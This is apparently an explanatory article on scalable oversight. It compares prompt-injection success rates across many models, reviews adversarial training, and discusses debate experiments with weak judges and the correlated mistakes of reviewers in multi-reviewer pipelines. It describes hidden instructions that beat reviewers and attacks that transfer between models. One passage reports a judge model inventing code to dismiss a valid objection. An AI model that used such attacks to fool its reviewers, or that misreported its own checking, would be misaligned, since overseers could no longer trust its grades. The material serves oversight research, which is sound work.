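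With only 13 models, this result can't rule out an effect of capability. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.74 to +0.29, which includes both a strong protective effect and a mild harmful one. In a sample this small, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.55 in either direction to reach significance, so an experiment of this size would fail to detect a true correlation of −0.5 more often than not.

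The real sample is even weaker than that, because three of the 13 models come from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and two from Amazon, and models from the same company share much of their training. All 13 were also fairly capable, which makes any effect of capability harder to see.

Even a small sample can rule out the claim that capability alone determines how often attacks succeed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Much of the difference comes from computer-use scenarios, in which 16.2% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded. Kimi K2 couldn't attempt these scenarios because it doesn't read images. Even without them, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of any model. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*,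 from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also notes that attack success did not consistently track capability.

Among Anthropic's models, the attack success rate does rise as capability falls, from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 1.0% against the mid-sized Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against the small Haiku 4.5. Comparing models from one company removes most of the differences between companies, but three models would fall in the expected order by chance one time in six. Haiku 4.5 was also the only one of the three with thinking switched on.

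The order was partly different in another test. When Anthropic attacked the same three models in a web browser, without extra safeguards, the attack success rates were 8.0% for Opus, 12.0% for Haiku and 13.8% for Sonnet. Opus was the most resistant in both tests, but this time Haiku, the smallest model, was more resistant than Sonnet, the mid-sized one.

### The 2026 models

In July 2026, Anthropic published a newer comparison in its system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5. The comparison used a successor to the competition, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they tended to work on several models. All the models could think before responding. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

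| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

In this test, which company made a model mattered more than where the model ranked among that company's models. Sonnet 5 is a step below Anthropic's best models, but attackers beat it less than a third as often as they beat Sol, OpenAI's flagship. Some caution is warranted because Anthropic ran the test on its competitors' models as well as its own. However, it tested its own models without additional safeguards, while the competitors' models may have had some, which would have favored the competitors.

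Capability seems to matter within the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Terra as the lower-cost option and Luna as the fastest and cheapest, and attacks from outside OpenAI succeeded more than twice as often against Luna as against Sol, the flagship. But the order was reversed in OpenAI's own tests of hidden instructions. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, those attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These rates are close, so the cheaper models are probably about as resistant as Sol to OpenAI's attacks and much less resistant to attacks from elsewhere.

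Repeated attempts help an attacker less than they would if each attempt were independent. A single attempt beat Sol 3.1% of the time. With 15 independent attempts, at least one would succeed about 38% of the time, but the actual figure was 20.0%. Some scenarios are easy to break and others hard, so an attacker who has failed ten times is probably facing a hard one. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a similar pattern in an earlier Gray Swan test. A single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded in 63%, whereas the figure for 100 independent attempts would have been over 99%.

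That 4.7% is also about nine times the same model's rate in the competition, because Gray Swan had picked stronger attacks for this test. A success rate depends on both the model and the attacks, so rates from different tests can't be compared directly.

Anthropic's system card also reports tests with attackers that adapt. For coding and computer use, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. In the browser test, professional attackers supplied the attacks, with ten attempts at each. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded without added safeguards, first with thinking on, then off. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 only with thinking on.

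| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% / 0.41% | 0.54% / 0.39% | 3.70% / 4.30% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% / 0.29% | 2.25% / 6.04% | 0.93% / 1.01% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% / 17.44% | 7.14% / 6.21% | 31.5% / 17.8% |

The browser results are the clearest evidence against capability as the main cause. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 describes the company's recent Opus and Mythos models as more capable than Sonnet 5, yet browser attacks succeeded about 32 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5. In computer use, Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5. General ability shouldn't change between two such similar tasks. Training that covers some settings better than others could produce this pattern, although Anthropic doesn't give that explanation. The choice of attacks could also have favoured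 one model.

Opus 5 was far more resistant than Opus 4.8 in all three settings. Part of the gap in the coding test may come from the method, because the automated attacker had practised on an earlier set of models before it was used on the new ones. If that earlier set included Opus 4.8, the attacker had more practice against it than against Opus 5.

Thinking had no consistent effect on attack success. For Opus 4.8, it cut the success rate in coding by more than half but raised the rate in browser use from 17.8% to 31.5%. When Dziemian and colleagues reran saved attacks on Kimi K2, 35% worked without thinking and 30% with it. Reasoning helps a reviewer most when there is a claim to check, and hidden commands often contain none.

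Safeguards outside the model can make these differences almost irrelevant. Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards combines a detector that scans incoming text for injected instructions with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. With both running, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5. A grader would benefit from the detector but probably not from the classifier, because a grader's only action is to give a mark, and an undeserved mark looks the same as a deserved one.

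These rankings are already becoming outdated. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the 28-scenario benchmark, and by November it had released Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the newer model the world's most powerful.

### Training against an attacker

To train models to resist attacks, OpenAI trained an attacker, GPT-Red, at the same time as a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when it caused a failure, such as getting a defender to obey a hidden instruction. The defenders earned rewards for both resisting the attack and finishing the original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used the trained attacker to generate training material for GPT-5.6.

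OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its normal capabilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests. GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, now succeed against Sol 0.05% of the time. One type of attack worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but works on Sol less than 10% of the time.

On the outside benchmark, Sol's rate was 20.0%, only slightly lower than the 20.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had already trained against earlier versions of GPT-Red, so this comparison shows only what the latest round of training added. But that round brought large gains against OpenAI's own attacker and almost none against attacks that people had devised in a competition. A model can learn to resist the attacks it trains on without learning a general rule about whose instructions to follow.

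Two models in the original competition also suggest that training against attacks is a poor guide to how a model will compare with others. Google says that training on adversarial data significantly improved the defences of its Gemini 2.5 models, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst of the 13 models. Meta's SecAlign 70B comes from a project to train models specifically against prompt injection. For their benchmark, Dziemian and colleagues kept up to nine successful attacks per model and scenario, with a total of 217 against SecAlign and 44 against Claude Opus 4.5, even though SecAlign faced fewer scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro and SecAlign might have done worse without the training.

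### Size with and without adversarial training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2024) comes closest to separating the effects of training and capability, because it compares models of different sizes before and after adversarial training. In adversarial training, a developer attacks a model, adds the successful attacks and the correct responses to its training data, and repeats the process. One of the paper's tasks was spam detection, which is a reviewing job.

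Without such training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports a similar result from jailbreak tests on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Attacking a larger model took more computation, but the larger models were not necessarily harder to jailbreak. A larger model uses more computation per attempt, so an attack can take more computation without needing more attempts.

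Model size helped more once training began. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn a defence but more computation overall, because each example took more to process. They were also often better at applying the defence to a kind of attack they had not trained on, which is where GPT-5.6's training seems to have fallen short. Capability therefore matters indirectly, by affecting how well a model learns from training.

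Howe and colleagues also compared how much each side has to spend. Let D be the computation a developer spends on adversarial training and A the computation an attacker needs to keep the same success rate. On a graph with logarithmic scales the relationship is close to a straight line, which means:

A is proportional to D^s

The slope s was below 1, so the spending required of the attacker grows more slowly than the developer's. If s were 0.7, for instance, a developer who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only about 25 times as much. If both sides doubled their spending, the attacker would gain. Larger models reduced this advantage but did not remove it at the sizes tested. The security writer Bruce Schneier takes a similar view of the newer models in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), where he regards general prevention as impossible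 but says developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

### When a test measures obedience

Some tests of prompt injection use a harmless instruction, such as a request to include a certain word in the reply. Researchers can publish these tests safely, and a program can score them. But a model may comply because the request is harmless. More capable models are usually better at following instructions, so they may comply more often and look less secure.

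It would help to compare how often a model follows the same request when it comes from the user and when it appears inside a submission. Suppose a small model follows the request 25% of the time from the user and 20% of the time from a submission, while a large model follows it 99% and 40% of the time. On a test that used only submissions, the large model would look twice as vulnerable. But the small model follows the submission 80% as often as it follows the user, compared with about 40% for the large model, so the small model barely distinguishes between the two sources.

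The competition largely avoids this problem because every target action was clearly against the user's interests. A very weak model can still seem to resist because it can't carry out the action. The most useful test for a grader is to put an instruction to change the mark in a submission, then compare the mark it gets with the marks for ordinary submissions of the same quality.

### Separating the two causes

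Comparisons of released models can't settle whether training matters more than capability, because a company's most capable model may also be its most carefully trained. The invented success rates below show how misleading such comparisons can be.

| Model | Without resistance training | With resistance training |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 15% |
| Large | 38% | 5% |

If a company releases only the untrained small model and the trained large one, outsiders see persuasion rates of 40% and 5% and may attribute the whole 35-point difference to size. Size alone accounts for 2 points and training alone for 25. The other 8 come from the combination, because the same training lowers the large model's rate more.

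A proper experiment would test every combination of model size and amount of adversarial training. Researchers would take base models of several sizes from one family, give them identical general training, and then give copies of each no adversarial training, a little or a lot. An attacker with a fixed budget would then adapt to each finished model, using some kinds of attack that none of the models had trained on. Thinking would be on for all the models or off for all of them. The researchers would also submit good and bad work without any attack, to check that resistant models were still judging its quality.

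For hidden instructions, current evidence suggests that training matters more than capability. Models with similar exam scores differ widely in their resistance, a less capable model from one company can resist better than another company's flagship, and Howe and colleagues found that size alone did not reliably help. The strongest evidence for capability is the link Panfilov and colleagues found between capability and resistance to jailbreaks across 29 target models. But as in any comparison of released models, the more capable ones may simply have had better safety training.

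Training probably protects a reviewer less well against false arguments than against commands. A reviewer can safely ignore every command in a submission, because a submission shouldn't contain any, but training it to ignore arguments often makes it worse at accepting corrections. To tell a sound proof from a flawed one, a reviewer must be able to follow the proof or get help from someone who can.

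## Can a weak judge decide well between stronger debaters?

A judge that can't follow a proof may do better if another capable model looks for flaws and points them out. This is the idea behind **debate**, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker model or a person reads the exchange and picks one. Researchers usually compare debate with **consultancy**, in which a single model argues for one answer. They typically assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so the judge can't simply trust it.

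An opposing debater can help a weak judge because checking one step is easier than searching for a bad one. Suppose a proof has 40 steps, one of them false, and a judge reading alone finds the false step 20% of the time. If an opponent points to step 23, the same judge might recognize the error 80% of the time. It then matters much less how smoothly the rest of the proof reads. But a dishonest debater can also attack a sound step, so the judge benefits only if it checks objections instead of believing them. The case for debate assumes that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one.

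A judge's accuracy in consultancy also shows how well it discriminates. If it accepts the consultant's answer in a share a of cases when the answer is right and b when it is wrong, and the two cases are equally common, then:

accuracy = ½ × a + ½ × (1 − b) = ½ + ½ × (a − b)

The difference a − b is Youden's J, the measure used earlier for graders. A judge with 54% accuracy accepts right answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

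### A judge that lacks the text

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made their judges weak by hiding information from them. The debaters and consultants could read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens. The judge saw only a question about the story, two possible answers and the arguments. A program marked each quotation that matched the story exactly. Debate and consultancy both had three rounds and a total limit of 900 words.

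| How the judge decided | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, without the story | 48% | 60% |
| After consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| After debate | 76% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because persuasive skill helped the side with the right answer more than the other side. When consultants argued without an opponent, however, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate. Persuasive skill can therefore help a judge when debaters argue against each other, at least when the honest side has good evidence to quote.

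Weaker judges benefited less from the debate. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy dropped significantly after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's stayed high. The model judges also favored longer arguments, and some accepted unverified quotations despite instructions not to. Judges did better when debaters could send only quotations than when debaters could also use their own words, so letting debaters argue freely helped the dishonest side.

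A judge that can verify claims still needs good judgment. A debater can quote a genuine passage that has little to do with the question, and the judge may give it too much weight because a program has confirmed that the quote is real. A fact-checking tool could also hurt an honest debater if the judge assumes that a claim missing from the text is false. A weak judge that can make only a few checks may check the wrong claims.

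The judges in this experiment were able to understand the story but couldn't read it. GPT-4-Turbo even judged debates between copies of itself. Model judges that could read the story reached 92.5%, so debate gave the judges without it much of the information they were missing, but not all of it. A grader can normally read the whole submission, so it is more likely to have trouble understanding the work than to lack information.

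### A judge that lacks the ability

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested judges with less information than the debaters and judges with less capability. In three of its nine sets of questions, only the debaters could read the article that the questions were about. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The debaters were all Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

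With a hidden article, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, which did no better than it did alone. Simply giving the judge the article worked better than debate, even for Gemma 7B. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the benefit mostly disappeared:

| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
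| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Lower |

Debate still beat consultancy on these questions, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat, so they also looked at cases where the stronger model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Without an opponent, the model convinced judges about as often when its choice was wrong as when it was right. When it faced an opponent, judges rejected many more of its wrong choices, but also more of its right ones. That may be worthwhile for a reviewer whose main job is to catch bad work.

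Asking the judges to reason step by step either made no significant difference or made them worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges followed their own reasoning and ignored the debaters' better reasoning. They also point out that developers mostly train models to answer questions directly, so a model trained to judge debates might do better.

### What a judge does with an objection

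Experiments with newer models give clearer evidence of when an opponent helps. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution. Another copy, the critic, decided whether to agree and explained why. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution with no critic.

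The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's F1 scores for right and wrong solutions. The F1 score for right solutions combines the share of the judge's "right" verdicts that are correct with the share of right solutions it identifies, and the score for wrong solutions works the same way. A judge therefore can't score well by always giving the same verdict. The last column below shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had done some of their own checking, first without the critic and then with it.

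| Debater and judge | Problems solved alone (debater / judge) | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B, code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B and 20B, code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
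| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B, code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic cut the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points without making the judge reject many more correct solutions. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. The first pair's gain is less certain because it fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

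Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it recognizes wrong solutions better than the judge does and the judge checks the critic's claims. Neither condition held in the last two pairs. The GPT-OSS critic was slightly worse than its judge working alone, and the Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. Because both conditions failed together, the experiment can't show how much the lack of checking mattered by itself. The explanation is also a hypothesis, since it rests on only five pairs.

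*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same experiments, describes two of the debates. In one that went well, the task was to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, s. The proposer's program treated the request as impossible only when s was less than n. But the root's subtree contains all n nodes, and each of the other n − 1 nodes has a subtree of at least one, so the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases, found no problem and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum and suggested testing three nodes with a total of 3, which the program would try to build although the minimum is 5. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, tried the case and rejected the program.

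The other debate went wrong even though the critic's objection was easier to check. GPT-OSS 120B had written a program that used a formula that works only when n is at least 1. The critic correctly objected that the program fails when n is 0. The judge, GPT-OSS 20B, then made a table of test cases and wrote in the row for 0 that the program handles this case separately, but the program contains no such instruction. When n is 0, its loop never runs, the variable m keeps its starting value of 1, and the program prints 4, which is wrong. The judge rejected the objection with high confidence.

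The judge had the relevant fact and needed only to trace a loop that does nothing. Instead, it invented a line of code that would have resolved the objection. Its table would look careful to anyone who didn't compare it with the program, so a supervisor can't rely on the appearance of checking.

### When debate leaves a small judge guessing

A debate can be worse than no help for the smallest judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate pairs of claims about little-known developments in science and technology. No text was hidden from the judges. Before and after the debate, each judge chose the claim it believed.

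| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2, Gemma 3 4B and people were statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B started with a fair amount of knowledge but ended no more accurate than chance. Two other small open models also became less accurate, though not significantly.

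People improved the most, but they had the most room to improve. Their final accuracy was well below that of every model in the table except Gemma 3 4B. A separate group read a debate before discussing it with other people. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the reading, but the gain was not statistically significant.

Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell by 6.3 points after debate and 7.8 points after consultancy, so the opponent gave it little protection. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, but these models probably knew many of the facts already. When a judge already knows the right answer, debate exposes it to a skilled argument for the wrong one.

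A strong judge can also use a debate to defend a belief it has been told to hold. When the researchers gave judges a false general belief about a topic, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% before the debate to 5.6% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The prompt told judges to answer from the assigned viewpoint but revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so part of this difference may come from how each model weighed those two instructions.

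Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, gave small judges much harder questions, keeping only those on which two stronger models disagreed and one of them was right. The judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, answered 19.6% correctly on their own and 49.2% after a debate. But the debate had narrowed the options to two, so picking between them at random would have scored 50%.

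The judges did better when each model explained its answer separately and neither replied to the other, scoring 57.0%. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, GPT-4o mini scored only 34.7% and 32.6% after debates between the two pairs of models, compared with 58.0% and 51.2% after separate explanations. The exchange seems to have made the wrong side more convincing in those debates.

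Jiang and colleagues propose that the two stronger models should work together instead. Each tries to find the exact point of disagreement and may adopt the other's answer. The judge's accuracy is then approximately:

accuracy = P(the models agree on the right answer) + q × P(they still disagree)

Here q is the chance that the judge picks the right side of a remaining disagreement. In an ordinary debate neither side can concede, so accuracy equals q, which is about 49% for these judges. Working together raised accuracy to 62.1%.

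The procedure helped mostly because it left the judge little to decide. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o mini accepted at least 99.5% of those agreements. It almost never rejected a wrong answer that both models had settled on. Always trusting the more accurate of the two models would have given 64.6% accuracy, slightly better than the procedure. The method also assumes that both models are honestly looking for the right answer, and a reviewer can't assume that about a persuader.

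### Does the gap matter, or the judge's own level?

Panfilov and colleagues fitted a formula for jailbreaks in which success depends only on the difference in capability between attacker and target. If debate worked the same way, upgrading the judge and the debaters equally would not change how well the judge decides. Alternatively, a judge may need a certain level of ability, above which stronger debaters do little harm.

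Experiments that use the same debaters for every judge can't decide between these explanations, because a weaker judge then has both a lower level and a larger gap. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, varied both sides. They gave each model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and it predicts a judge's chance of success as:

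chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J) / 400))

J is the judge's rating and D the debaters'. The researchers then fitted lines to show how each rating changes with a model's general ability:

J = j₀ + m_J × judge's general ability
D = d₀ + m_D × debaters' general ability

If the slopes m_J and m_D are equal, only the gap in general ability matters. If m_D is zero, only the judge's level matters. For example, suppose a judge succeeds 60% of the time, and the general ability of the judge and the debaters then rises by 200 points. With equal slopes, the judge still succeeds 60% of the time. If m_J is 0.5 and m_D is zero, the judge's rating rises by 100 points and its success rate rises to about 73%.

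The results for debate were close to the second case. On three of the four question sets, judges' ratings rose with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat. On the fourth, both were mostly flat. But the same model argued both sides, so a more capable debater also made the honest side stronger. The flat debater ratings therefore don't show that a judge would be safe if a strong liar faced a weak honest opponent. Each set also had only 20 questions.

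Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability, allowing for intermediate models to supervise one another in a chain. They estimated 51.7% for debate and 9.4% to 13.5% for the other three games they studied. However, a judge that guesses wins half of all debates, while guessing almost never succeeds in the other games, so the debate result is only 1.7 percentage points better than chance.

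The code results from Elasky and colleagues are harder to explain by the gap between debater and judge. The Qwen3.5 debater's solve rate was 8.5 percentage points higher than its judge's, and the GPT-OSS debater's was 8.7 points higher than its judge's. Yet the critic added 14.0 points in the first pair and a statistically insignificant 1.4 in the second. The Qwen3.5 judge was the more capable judge, which fits the idea that judges need a minimum level of capability. Khan and colleagues' results also count against a simple gap rule, because better debaters widened the gap but made judges more accurate.

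Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps when the capability gap between judge and debaters is intermediate. In their view, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debaters to benefit, and the small open models were too far behind. GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation well, because it improved significantly even though it was probably closer to the debaters than Claude Sonnet 4 was. GPT-5.2 belongs to the same generation of leading models as Claude Opus 4.5, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 is older and mid-sized. The researchers call their interpretation tentative, and they did not vary the gap directly.

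If a judge needs some minimum ability, the evidence better fits an ability to check objections than an ability to solve the problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself, but it checked the critic's objections and gained 14 points. GPT-OSS 20B solved 59.0% of the programming problems but often didn't check the critic's objections. The gap in ability between critic and judge still matters in one respect, because a critic that is no better than the judge can add little to what the judge can work out alone.

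To separate the two explanations properly, researchers would need to keep the same judge while changing the debaters, and make the dishonest debater stronger than the honest one in some debates. Until then, someone choosing a judge can test it on a small set of answers already known to be right or wrong, using a critic whose objections are half sound and half mistaken. A judge that accepts both kinds equally often is just believing the critic, and the critic is no help if the judge rejects both.

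## What follows for pipelines with several reviewers?

A critic helps a weak judge only if it notices something the judge would have missed. The same is true of a second reviewer when several models check a submission and all must accept it. Suppose the first reviewer accepts 5% of bad submissions and the second accepts 20%. If their mistakes are independent, both accept 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of bad submissions. But the bad submissions that the first reviewer accepts are probably harder to catch than average. If the second accepts 60% of those, both accept 0.05 × 0.60 = 3%.

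Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two false positive rates, and ρ the correlation between the reviewers' mistakes on bad submissions:

joint misses = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

| Overlap in the example | ρ | Bad work accepted by both | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
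|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 0 | 1% | 80% |
| 60% of the first reviewer's misses | 0.23 | 3% | 40% |
| All of the first reviewer's misses | 0.46 | 5% | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.23 triples the joint misses. At 0.46, the highest value these two error rates allow, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first one missed.

Extra reviewers also reject more good work. If three reviewers each wrongly reject 5% of good submissions, and their errors are independent, together they reject 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Overlapping errors help here, because three reviewers that wrongly reject the same submissions together reject only 5%.

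Suppose 100 of 1,000 submissions are bad and each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of good work. The first reviewer alone accepts 5 bad submissions and rejects 45 good ones. With a second reviewer, assuming the 60% overlap on bad work and independent mistakes on good work, the pipeline accepts 3 bad submissions and rejects about 88 good ones. It therefore catches two more bad submissions but wrongly rejects about 43 more good ones. That tradeoff may be reasonable for keeping a security flaw out of a program, but it is a poor one for grading essays.

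### Attacks that beat the strongest model

Dziemian and colleagues measured this overlap directly for hidden instructions. After the public competition, they reran 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded against at least one model, testing them on all 13 models in the competition and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, 25% to 64% worked on other vulnerable models, but none worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

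These figures are compatible because far more attacks beat a vulnerable model than a strong one. Suppose 10 attacks beat the strong model, 600 beat the weak one and 6 beat both. Then 60% of the attacks that beat the strong model also beat the weak one, but only 1% of those that beat the weak model also beat the strong one.

An operator who puts a weak reviewer behind a strong one can expect a modest benefit. At the competition's rates, the weak reviewer would stop between 19% and 56% of the attacks that had already beaten the strong one. Running the strong reviewer a second time might do about as well. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, up to half failed. An operator who has only the weak reviewer gains much more by adding the strong one.

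The overlap could be larger or smaller in other settings. Participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which may have inflated the overlap. But some attacks were general, such as a group of 63 nearly identical ones that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

The rerun rates don't predict how often attacks succeed in deployment, because every attack in the set had already worked at least once. Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5% of the reruns but only 0.5% of the original attempts. The set also contains many more attacks that first worked on vulnerable models than on resistant ones, and a different mix would give a different average. Some attacks failed when rerun on the same model, so their original success was partly luck. In ordinary use, most submissions contain no attack, but a determined attacker would write one for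 the particular pipeline.

### How alike are reviewers' mistakes?

Reviewers also share mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* with a score called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). For each multiple-choice question, they multiply the probabilities that two models give to each option and add the products. This gives the chance that the models would pick the same answer, and the average over all questions is the observed agreement. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the score corrects for the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies, using the same formula as Cohen's kappa.

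If two models each give the right option an average probability of 80% on four-choice questions, their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.65. An observed agreement of 0.75 then gives a CAPA of about 0.28. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, whereas a plain correlation of errors counts them as the same failure.

Across 130 models, CAPA, a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, rose with capability, even between models from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. When nine judges marked free-text answers without a reference solution, they gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen 2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model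 41%. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They acknowledge that these results are correlations, since nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a question wrongly. On one set of four-choice questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models again agreed more, even after controlling for whether they shared a developer. This is good evidence of shared misconceptions, but it doesn't show how often both models are wrong on the same question, which a pipeline's operator needs to know.

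Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, comes closer to that. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. For k judges whose mistakes have an average correlation of ρ:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.39, the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. The panel was 72.0% accurate, and its best member was 71.8% accurate. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. People also disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the "mistakes" are defensible readings. But on the items where at least 80% of people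 agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes.

Asking one model several times is worse than asking several different models, because its repeated votes are highly correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by the same Qwen3 model on one test set. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes give about as much information as 1.04 independent votes.

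Choosing reviewers from different companies helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models, mostly through classifiers trained on the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint misses fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, joint misses rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The benefit is limited because diversity shrinks only the formula's second term, and the first term, p₁p₂, made up about half of the joint misses. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a pair is much more informative than knowing who made the models.

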